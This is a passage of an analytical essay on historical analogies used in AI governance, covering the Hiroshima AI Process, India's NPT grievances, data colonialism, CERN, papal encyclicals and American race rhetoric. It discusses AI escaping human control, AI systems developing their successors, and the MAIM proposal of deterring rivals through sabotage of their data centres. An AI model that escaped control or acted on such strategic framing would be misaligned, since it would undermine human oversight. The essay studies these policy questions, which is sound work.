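In May 2023 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, which he represented in parliament. The leaders laid wreaths for the victims of the atomic bomb and toured the Peace Memorial Museum (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Visit to Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum*, 2023). In its account of the summit, the Government of Japan recalls that Hiroshima was the first city to suffer an atomic attack. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Japan tried to use this symbolism to build consensus among the leaders on global challenges.

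Kishida also used the summit to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on rules for generative AI. Officials do not seem to have attached any lesson about the atomic bomb to the name. A news agency report in Arab News Japan before the summit treated the AI talks and the museum visit as separate matters, and *G-7 Leaders Confront Human Cost of Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2023) describes a separate joint statement on nuclear arms. When the Government of Japan (2024) presented the results of the process, it stressed speed, quoting the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo's praise for a framework agreed within seven months. Japan also tends to name such talks after the host city, as it did with the "Osaka Track" on international data flows in 2019.

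The name "Hiroshima AI Process" therefore recalls the atomic bombing without matching the countries and events involved to those of today. Such a comparison would have been awkward, because someone would have had to stand for the United States, whose president was in the room. The process also places far milder demands on governments than anything proposed for the bomb in 1946. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct, under which companies test advanced systems before release, report serious incidents and label AI-generated content. The code mentions nuclear weapons only as something that AI might help people to build.

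Tanaka (2023), in *Following conclusion of Hiroshima Summit, Part 1*, writes that survivors of the bombing watched the summit in the hope of progress towards abolishing nuclear weapons. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the attack as a schoolgirl, called the meeting a failure because the leaders' statement defended nuclear deterrence. Two years later, the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Where we are now* reported fading hopes for a world without nuclear weapons. These reactions are little evidence of what survivors or the city think of AI, but they suggest that people in Hiroshima saw the summit as an occasion to discuss the bomb itself rather than to compare it with something else.

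Religious leaders have made the comparison more directly. In July 2024 representatives of several faiths met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed declaration. The organisers said they had chosen the city because it shows what destructive technology can do. In a message to the meeting, Pope Francis repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### India and the treaty it refused

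India helped negotiate the NPT in the 1960s but declined to sign it. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, qualified because it tested a bomb in October 1964. India had not tested one by the cutoff, so by joining it would have renounced nuclear weapons while its neighbour kept them. In return, the five recognised powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. Indian diplomats called these terms discriminatory, and in 1998, after India's second round of nuclear tests, the politician Jaswant Singh called them "nuclear apartheid".

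Asterisk lists France, China, Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the other countries that initially stayed out, some of them with weapons programmes. India's principle of equality and its wish to keep the option of a bomb both led it to stay out, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

The principle remains official policy for nuclear arms. India told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wants disarmament to be "universal, non-discriminatory, and verifiable", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. But Indian officials tend to make a different point when they compare AI with nuclear weapons, and neither of the following statements argues against an NPT for AI. In October 2024 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said AI would be as dangerous as nuclear bombs once were, and NDTV reports that he advised preparing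 for its effects. The Government of India's *AI in the military domain and its implications*, a submission to the UN, stresses AI's potential to reduce poverty in developing countries and calls for collective work on standards.

Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* proposes that India rally developing countries behind an "inverse" Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would set the same limits for every country, whereas the original treaty gave privileges to five states. Training a model would be capped at 10²⁸ arithmetic operations and running it at 10²¹. The training limit is 100,000 times what India's own language models had used, so India would have room to train larger ones. The limits would initially last ten years, with reviews every five.

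The proposal is formally equal but would in practice restrain only the leading American and Chinese companies. That is its purpose, and also why Washington and Beijing would probably refuse it, just as Truman would not give up his bombs first. Better methods would also weaken a fixed ceiling over time, as they would any limit on computing power. India does have some bargaining power. A report by NatStrat, an Indian research institute, argues that the country can demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders because it supplies many of their customers, much of their talent and a great deal of data.

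Indian writers have had a more immediate grievance than a hypothetical treaty, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the United States issued in January 2025 and repealed that May. It sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips those below the first tier could buy. India was in the second tier. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) says the controls treated countries in India's position as followers rather than partners. The German institute MERICS also compared the tiers with American control of nuclear technology in the Cold War, so the comparison isn't limited to countries that stayed out of the NPT.

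*Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, published in The Indian Express, reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most capable models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and the restrictions ended on 1 July. The article calls the situation "an arms race with a gatekeeper" and urges India to build its own capacity in chips, energy and data centres.

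The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporters, is a closer nuclear precedent for these measures than the NPT, because exporters can restrict sales to a country without its consent, while a treaty requires its signature. The exporters organised after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, to prevent a repetition. India had used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Indians remember decades of denied technology, while the exporters remember that India broke the spirit of an agreement. Both memories are accurate, so an American official can cite this history to support restrictions on AI exports as easily as an Indian can cite it to oppose them.

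The same history of nuclear sharing supports a demand for access to AI. In December 1953, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civil nuclear technology in his Atoms for Peace proposal. In Pakistan, which also stayed out of the NPT, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) uses that offer to ask whether developing countries will own AI or only rent it.

C. Raja Mohan, a scholar of Indian foreign policy, draws a lesson from nuclear history that is more critical of India. In *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, published in The Indian Express during the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, he recalls that the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Bhabha argued there for sharing advanced technology with poor countries, while securing help for India's own programme from the United States, Canada,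 Britain and France. Raja Mohan writes that after Bhabha died in 1966, India misread nuclear politics and became isolated. China and South Korea started civil nuclear power later and now dominate reactor exports to developing countries.

Civilsdaily's *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI* summarises an earlier article of his, which warns against treating India as an exception. He regards India's long campaign for disarmament as a distraction that deprived it of technology and influence. He advises the government to work closely with the United States and let private companies lead. Supporters of an inverse NPT draw on the same national history, but he thinks the mistake was to spend so much effort protesting about unequal rules.

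Some Indian commentators support nuclear-style controls. The Pioneer's *Global AI framework* calls for a framework like the NPT or the UN's climate panel. In October 2026 twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. India didn't sign, but The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* favours IAEA-style inspections of the most capable systems. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, supports a temporary, verifiable pause in AI development, provided that American and Chinese companies can't use it to preserve their lead. This condition is essentially India's old objection.

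India's absence from the October appeal is therefore weak evidence that memories of the NPT guide its policy. A simpler explanation, from analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), is that India isn't at the frontier of AI development, so it is more concerned with the spread of AI through its economy than with a slowdown.

### Data and empire

Another comparison popular in formerly colonised countries, judging by scholarship and speeches, is between data extraction and colonial rule. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and the Mexican-born scholar Ulises Mejias argued that technology companies treat data from people's daily lives as a free resource, much as empires treated land and labour. They called this "data colonialism". The Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane made a related argument in 2020 about the "algorithmic colonization"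 of Africa by Western companies.

The best-known Indian version of the colonial comparison came from Mukesh Ambani, the head of Reliance Industries. In January 2019 he recalled Gandhi's struggle against political colonisation and called for a new movement against "data colonisation", so that Indians would own and control Indian data. The comparison implies that governments should keep data within their borders, tax or share the profits that foreign companies make from it, and build local alternatives. Reliance runs a large telephone and internet business that would benefit from such rules.

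Critics say "colonialism" is too strong a word. Colonial governments ruled by force, seized territory, and enslaved or killed large numbers of people, whereas someone who opens an account with a foreign company keeps their land and their vote. Data also differs from land because a company can copy a recording without depriving the speaker of it. And an independent government can regulate foreign companies, as India did in 2018 when its central bank ordered companies to store payment data in the country. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that the violence differs, but reply that both systems have the same function of appropriating resources and concentrating the gains elsewhere.

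That reply is stronger for some parts of the AI industry than others. Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer earned less than two dollars an hour, while most of the commercial value went to the United States. This is a direct exchange of cheap labour for distant profit, and the ordinary remedy is better wages and working conditions. The comparison is looser for data, and it can hide a domestic problem, since an Indian company that collects personal data may exploit people as thoroughly as a foreign one.

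In his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, Pope Leo XIV also warns of a digital age that is "colonial in another form", according to Fides News Agency's *“Magnifica humanitas” and the risk of the digital age*.

### Bletchley, CERN and Airbus

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and thousands of others broke German ciphers during the Second World War. Like Hiroshima, Bletchley Park is mainly a symbol, but in this case the host intended the symbolism. The site links Britain with the early history of computing and with a team of scientists who helped the state in an emergency. Governments at the summit agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI, and several companies agreed to let governments test their models.

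Bletchley Park fits the idea that a government needs its own experts, but it is a poor model for international cooperation because it was a secret operation in which one side of a war read the other's messages. China, which signed the summit's declaration, would have no obvious place in that story. Poles have long objected to accounts that leave out the Polish mathematicians who first broke the German Enigma cipher in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in 1939. The symbol also didn't determine what later summits discussed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the series moved from the existential risks of AI at Bletchley, through Seoul and Paris, to its real-world effects at New Delhi.

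CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more practical model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford to compete with the United States alone. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" ask governments to pool computing power and researchers in the same way. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared her planned AI gigafactories to CERN. She said these large shared computing centres would serve scientists and companies of every size.

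The comparison with CERN works well for the cost of the equipment but less well for the results. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. Discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be sold, so its members had little reason to quarrel over ownership. A powerful AI model is worth a lot of money and could help an army or a criminal. A European laboratory that built one would have to decide whether to publish it, with no precedent from CERN to follow.

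Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, copy a narrower part of CERN. Amandeep Singh Gill is the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, and Vilas Dhar heads an American foundation. They point to the network that connects 170 computing centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 physicists access to CERN's data. They credit its success to sustained work on common protocols, user authentication and governance as well as to hardware. For AI they ask governments for three things:

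- basic standards for access to shared computing power;
- data partnerships, starting with health, agriculture and multilingual applications;
- training and support for regulators.

This version avoids most of the difficulty about ownership, since it asks countries to share machines and some data, not a finished model.

Airbus is the commercial alternative. French and German firms set it up in 1970 with government loans, and other European partners joined later. In 2018 the German economics minister, Peter Altmaier, called for something similar in AI. The policy is to pick a European champion and support it until it can compete with the Americans. Airbus shows that this can succeed, but it didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Governments could wait for repayment because an airliner sells for decades, but developers replace AI models within months, and a company that is always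 a year late may never catch up. Airbus also had essentially one product and very few rivals, whereas a European AI company would face several well-funded American and Chinese competitors.

### The Vatican and the industrial revolution

The Vatican compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, an analogy that involves no foreign rival. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. It defended private property, but also fair wages and the right to form workers' associations. When Robert Prevost became pope in May 2025, he took the name Leo XIV. Two days later he told the cardinals that the church was responding to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI (Crux 2025).

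He signed his own encyclical a year later, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Fortune (2026) reads the date and the name as signs that he wants the church to respond to AI as it did to the upheavals of industrialization. This evidence is strong for this subject because the pope explained the comparison himself and has kept to it for a year. It covers the church's leadership and doesn't show how many Catholics agree.

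The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Pope Leo, in his encyclical on AI, asks governments to make AI reduce inequality, improve conditions for workers and limit companies' power over computing resources. Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) adds that he calls for stricter national and international regulation and appeals for people to "disarm AI", which includes freeing it from a mentality of armed competition. So the pope also uses the language of arms control, but he applies it to commercial competition as well.

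The industrial revolution is a better analogy than the bomb for the economic effects of AI. It involved a general technology, private owners, and gains that reached workers slowly. It also suggests that institutions respond late, since *Rerum Novarum* appeared about a century after the first cotton mills. But nineteenth-century workers could bargain because factories stopped without them. If AI replaces workers in large numbers, strikes will have less force, and governments would have to secure workers' share of the gains in some other way, such as taxes or public ownership. Factory owners also never had to consider a system escaping human control, so the analogy offers little guidance on that danger.

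### Asking the public about stories of AI weapons

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 adults online in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They had planned to include China and Russia, but YouGov, the polling company that ran the survey, didn't obtain legal approval there. The Indian survey was in English, so it missed most of the population.

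The questionnaire had ten questions, five of them open-ended. The article reports on the five that dealt with stories and regulation. Respondents first read descriptions of four kinds of story about AI in war, which the researchers had adapted from a catalogue of mainly English-language works:

- **Dominance.** AI produces smarter weapons that can attack or protect people.
- **Uprising.** A malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators.
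- **Alienation.** AI raises the question of what it means to be human.
- **Gratification.** AI gives people companionship, protection and service.

They said which stories they knew and which had influenced their thinking most. They wrote down anything in their own country's popular media that the four stories overlooked. They also said whether popular culture had influenced their view on regulating such weapons, and explained their answer.

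In all four countries, dominance was the best-known and most influential story. Uprising came second in influence everywhere except Japan, where 34 per cent said none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India. People in several countries connected the uprising story with the *Terminator* films. Many also worried that people would use AI weapons for bad purposes, a danger the catalogue had not treated separately, and others worried that the weapons would malfunction.

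The open answers also revealed national differences:

| Country | Respondents | Popular culture influenced their view on regulation | "Don't know" when asked to explain | What stood out in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 508 | 39% yes | 58% | Loss of human control; dependence on machines |
| India | 510 | 57% yes | 50% | Indian films; hopes that AI will help the army |
| Japan | 508 | 51% unsure | 76% | Opposition to war; a sense that Japan lags in military AI |
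| United States | 511 | 51% yes | 42% | Misuse, malfunction and economic harm |

More than a quarter of the Indian participants named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Enthiran* (released in Hindi as *Robot*), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*. Some of these repeat the uprising story familiar from Hollywood. Japanese participants tended to mention whole genres, such as anime. They were mostly hostile to AI weapons, despite Japan's reputation for liking robots.

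Bode and colleagues conclude that respondents mostly supported regulation, but respondents weren't directly asked about this. The researchers inferred it from what people chose to write in the last answer. In Japan three-quarters wrote that they didn't know, so at most about 120 people there expressed a view. In India 15 per cent gave invalid answers, some apparently written by AI. Among those who expressed a view, support for regulation was common in every country, and only one Indian clearly opposed it. Many of them didn't connect that view with films or books, so the survey can't show that stories caused it. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their work as an interpretation of answers, not a statistical test.

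The quoted answers name films, television series, anime and authors, including Isaac Asimov and the French Renaissance writer François Rabelais. None names a historical event as a comparison for AI. The closest references are a Japanese respondent's mention of the country's "Peace Constitution", which renounces war, and a French respondent's mention of torture museums as proof of human cruelty. The Americans didn't mention China, despite the talk of an AI race. But the questions asked about fiction and popular media, so respondents had no particular reason to write about the past. To find out whether Japanese people think of Hiroshima when they think about AI weapons, researchers would have to ask without mentioning films.

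## 2024–2026: the Manhattan Project, deterrence and appeasement in American debate

From late 2024, American officials often cited the Manhattan Project when discussing AI. In 2023, Altman and Guterres had used nuclear history to argue for international control of AI. A congressional commission, and later the White House, instead took from it the lesson that a government can reach a decisive technology before its enemies if it gives its scientists enough money and urgency.

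### From a sales pitch to an executive order

Altman had used this version of the story himself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

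In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI as its first recommendation. It wanted the government to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies the same priority as urgent defence orders. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race" (Common Dreams, 2026).

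The commission did not mention who owned the original project. The army ran it, the government owned the plants and the bombs, and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors for a profit of one dollar. Under the commission's plan, private companies would receive public money and could presumably keep what they built.

It also left out that the Manhattan Project continued after its rival turned out not to be racing. Fear of a German bomb started the project, but by the end of 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. An AGI project could also continue after the reason for it had gone, so the evidence on whether China is racing matters a great deal. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, never mentions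 AGI. Several Chinese companies do say they are pursuing it, though with far less money than their American competitors.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at an apparently much lower cost. Six days later the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the next day Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. R1 surprised Americans as Sputnik had, but the comparison fits the technology less well, because the Soviet Union kept its rocket secret, whereas DeepSeek let anyone download R1, including its American competitors.

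David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Andreessen, who had long opposed safety regulation of AI, could welcome that conclusion. Trump had cancelled the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have been his reason. In 2025 the alarm over R1 served as an argument for less government. After the real Sputnik, Washington had founded public agencies and paid for science teaching, a response Sacks saw little value in.

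The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses the space race as its analogy instead. It says the United States is racing for global dominance in AI and must win "just like we won the space race". Its more than ninety measures include removing regulations, building data centres faster and tightening controls on chip exports. But the race to the Moon was publicly funded and had a finishing line, whereas a country that seeks lasting dominance has no point at which it can stop competing. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated during the space race. Kennedy proposed a joint lunar expedition in 1963, and in 1967 both countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

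In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a task the order calls "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for work in fields such as energy and materials. Despite the comparison, this was not the AGI programme the commission had requested.

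The comparison has some basis, since several of the department's laboratories grew out of the bomb project. But the Manhattan Project had a single goal and cost about two billion dollars at wartime prices, whereas the Genesis Mission has many goals and was launched by an executive order, which can't appropriate money. The order also mentions the wartime victory but not the bombed cities or the arms race that followed. Common Dreams, which is hostile to Trump, complains that he treated the Manhattan Project as a programme rather than a warning.

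### Who gained from the race

Altman's pitch is one of many examples Transformer gives of companies promoting the idea of a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the armed forces, called for more military spending on AI and won large contracts. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

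These examples show that the companies found the race story useful, not that they disbelieved it, and the article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. The companies also use the story to support conflicting policies, so it can't by itself explain which policy a company prefers. Anthropic has used the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology everywhere.

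The article quotes the companies' public arguments but includes no reply from them to the charge. It does disclose that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, funded some of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In March, Wang, Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI on the grounds that rivals would try to stop any one country from building a technology that could disarm them all.

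Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that premise in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that the imminent arrival of superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it, even if the technology posed no danger to humanity. A rival would therefore lose if the project succeeded, and would also lose if it escaped its makers' control. This gives the rival a reason to disable the project first, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

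Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They modelled the idea on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side fears | A nuclear attack | A rival that gains superintelligence or loses control of it |
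| What each side threatens | To retaliate after the attack | To disable the project before it succeeds |
| Why the other side holds back | It would lose its own cities | It would lose its project |
| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive a first strike | Timely knowledge of the project and a way to stop it |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, already describes relations between the leading AI powers and needs no treaty. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper advises governments to agree on a ladder of responses, from espionage and covert interference to open attack. It also recommends placing large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill many people.

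MAD deterred governments from using nuclear weapons, but it did not stop them from building thousands. The proposal is meant to prevent the building itself, so attacks on other countries' weapons programmes are closer precedents. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more money into a secret programme. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, although some Americans urged it to. The record of prevention is therefore mixed even against weak countries, and no nuclear superpower has openly attacked another's programme.

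The penalty under MAIM is also much smaller than in nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country would gain *V* from a successful bid for superintelligence and lose *C* from a failed one, and rivals would stop the bid with probability *q*. The threat deters the country if *qC* > (1 − *q*)*V*, or equivalently if *q* > *V*/(*V* + *C*). In nuclear deterrence, the country could lose its own cities. If that loss is twenty times the possible gain, even a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Sabotage might destroy only some data centres and a few years of work. If the possible gain is twenty times that loss, rivals must be able to stop more than 95 per cent of attempts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why MAIM might fail at a level of doubt under which nuclear deterrence could still work.

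The most obvious doubt is whether governments could detect a rival's progress in AI. Satellites can detect missile launches and data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside a data centre are doing. A country might also pull ahead through a better training method, without any new construction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that large AI projects are easy to spy on because they involve many people and poorly protected companies, and that governments could add inspections. Espionage probably would reveal a great deal. But the same paper recommends that companies guard their models against terrorists, and those protections will make spying harder for governments too.

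Even a well-informed rival would have to decide when to act. AI improves step by step, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear attack, so a government that waits for certainty may wait too long. *Superintelligence Strategy* identifies the main danger point as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human help and progress speeds up sharply. That is more definite than "superintelligence" but still a matter of degree. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems in his own company had been helping more and more to develop their successors since about the summer, according to Common Dreams. A Chinese official who read that would not have known whether the recursion was months away or had already begun.

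Nuclear red lines were vague too, as the proposal's defenders can point out, and the superpowers made them clearer through crises and talks. But they had decades to do it, and the Cuban crisis nearly ended in war. A rival could also make up for a small penalty by threatening something larger than a data centre. That raises *C* but makes the threat harder to believe, because the country under attack might have nuclear weapons of its own.

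The last row of the table raises a further problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a country that could protect its cities might be tempted to strike first. No treaty limits the defence of data centres, and their owners have strong commercial reasons to protect and disperse them.

### Selling the rope

The dispute over selling chips to China seems an obvious occasion for talk of appeasement. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In August Trump confirmed that he had allowed the sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December he approved sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China* reports that news of the December decision came just before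 a House committee met to discuss the need to win the AI arms race.

Few uses of the word "appeasement" about AI are known, although nobody seems to have counted them systematically. The clearest one, in the newsletter consensusdrift, rejects the charge. *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?* suggests that the H20 licence may have been "less about appeasement" than about priorities, because the United States needed Chinese rare-earth magnets for its weapons. By contrast, The New Republic recorded that a former ambassador and a *Washington Post* columnist were among those who brought up Chamberlain during the Ukraine crisis of 2022.

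Critics of the chip sales preferred another saying, Lenin's supposed prediction that capitalists would sell the communists "the rope with which we will hang them", though nobody has found the line in his writings. The Washington Times (2025) quoted it on 14 August 2025. That month the columnist Megan McArdle called Trump's share of the H20 money "fifteen percent of the rope we're selling to hang ourselves", a remark that Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute repeated with approval. After the December decision, the Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis calling the H200 sales a "unilateral concession", and the Washington Examiner ran the headline *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security*.

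The saying about capitalists selling the rope that will hang them probably fits these critics' complaint better than the Munich analogy does. Chamberlain made concessions because he feared a war, whereas the critics mostly accuse Trump of making them for money.

Criticism of American concessions in talks with China is similar. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Trump was "handing Xi Jinping some of our most advanced AI chips" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale of Advanced AI Chips to China*. She thought this might help him "curry favor" with Xi or with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had joined the president's flight to China in May 2026. On 3 December 2026 Ben Frankel wrote in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick* that "when a deal collides with national security, security gives way". His examples go back to 2018,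 when Trump worked to lift a ban on the Chinese company ZTE. Critics of the government's deference to AI companies at home, such as Transformer, write about lobbying and campaign money. Munich would be an odd comparison there, since Chamberlain was not giving way to British firms.

The appeasement charge is worth testing even if few people make it explicitly. Khong's six tasks show what someone making it would have to defend.

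| Task | What Munich implies | How the chip sales compare |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | An aggressor demands a concession | China claims Taiwan, but it turned away the H20 |
| Stakes | A later war on worse terms | Better chips could help China's armed forces |
| Response | Refuse | Ban the sales |
| Chance of success | Good, if the West acts in time | Uncertain, given smuggling and China's own chipmakers |
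| Morality | Wrong to sacrifice a small country | No third country gives anything up; the seller is paid |
| Dangers | Those of delay | A ban could speed up Chinese chipmaking or raise the risk to Taiwan |

The comparison is strongest on the stakes, because Czech arms strengthened Germany and advanced chips would likewise strengthen China, whatever its leaders intended. It is weak on the usual lesson that concessions encourage an aggressor to demand more, because Hitler wanted the Sudetenland, whereas Beijing had reasons to refuse American chips, including its wish to build up its own industry. But a licence granted under pressure from China's limits on rare-earth magnet exports is closer to Chamberlain's concession.

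Munich is also a poor guide to the dangers of refusing a rival what it wants. American companies sold Japan oil and scrap metal for years while it fought in China, which supports the case against arming a rival. But when the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, the embargo helped convince Japan's leaders that they must attack soon. People who want to deny China chips need to consider both the sales and the effect of the embargo.

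### Chips and North Korea

Amodei made a blunter comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, saying that allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* reports that he also likened the sellers' boasts to pride in having made the weapons' casings, and suggests that he chose an unsubtle image on purpose. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, describes humanity as about to receive "almost unimaginable power" that it may not be mature enough to use, a belief that would make chips more than a commercial product.

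Senator Tim Kaine made a milder version of the argument in December 2025. He said in a press release, reposted by Blue Virginia, that people usually associate arms control with nuclear weapons, "but today, threats can come from a lot of places".

Nvidia's usual argument for exports is that they keep China dependent on American technology. *Nvidia fallout casts a long shadow over Trump-Xi meeting in China* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Huang impressed Trump with this argument. The company has also called export controls "misguided". Its general defence of exports doesn't directly address the North Korean comparison, but dependence is a real difference between the two cases, because a country that runs its AI on Nvidia's chips will want the next generation and the software that goes with them, whereas a country that has bought a bomb needs nothing more from the seller.

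However, a buyer's dependence gives the seller influence only if the seller is prepared to stop selling, which Nvidia opposes. Amodei is right that the seller can't take back what the buyer has already done with the chips. But his comparison wrongly treats a component as a finished weapon, and it uses North Korea, an isolated country, to stand for China, which has long had the bomb and makes its own AI chips. The research reactor that Canada supplied to India would be a better parallel, because it too was civilian technology that the recipient could turn to military use. Both men also have money at stake, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

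### The atomic monopoly and the "AI Hiroshima"

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes Beijing's view more seriously than most American writers on the AI race do. His 2 June paper compares the present with the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In his account, the United States now has a similar monopoly with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first shared it only with selected organisations. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to catch up within six to eighteen months.

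Ferguson reasons that China's leaders may fear an American cyberattack during that time and act first. Their most obvious move would be against Taiwan, for control of TSMC's chip factories. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over them. To avoid such a crisis, he wants the two powers to agree on arms control for AI and then stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, on the pattern of the NPT.

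Ferguson admits that the analogy is imperfect, and it supports his fears better than his case for negotiation. Stalin did not attack the United States during the atomic monopoly, but in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, a test of will much like the customs scenario. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it was behind, and Ferguson himself says that it would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He nevertheless expects China to want an agreement because it is behind. He argues that China has more to fear because, in his view, Truman showed a restraint that is missing in Washington today. That may be so, but a frightened government can also decide to catch up as fast as possible, as Stalin did.

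Ferguson also compares the world's 436 working nuclear reactors with its roughly 12,300 nuclear warheads to warn that people may put a new technology to military use first. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison exaggerates it, since one reactor can supply a large city for decades. Reactors produced 8.6 per cent of the world's electricity in 2022, by his own figures.

Timothy Garton Ash, another historian, doubts that even a catastrophe would bring governments together on AI. In *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, Garton Ash (2026) disagrees with Chatham House, a British research institute, which had argued that it would take a major crisis to produce global coordination. He finds that too optimistic. Only a handful of governments controlled the bomb, and they still took a quarter of a century to get from Hiroshima to the NPT. AI, he writes, is like "ten separate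 Manhattan projects run by fiercely competing corporations". He adds that a disaster would hurt some countries and companies more than others, and that AI has "no obvious logic of 'mutually assured destruction'" to restrain America and China.

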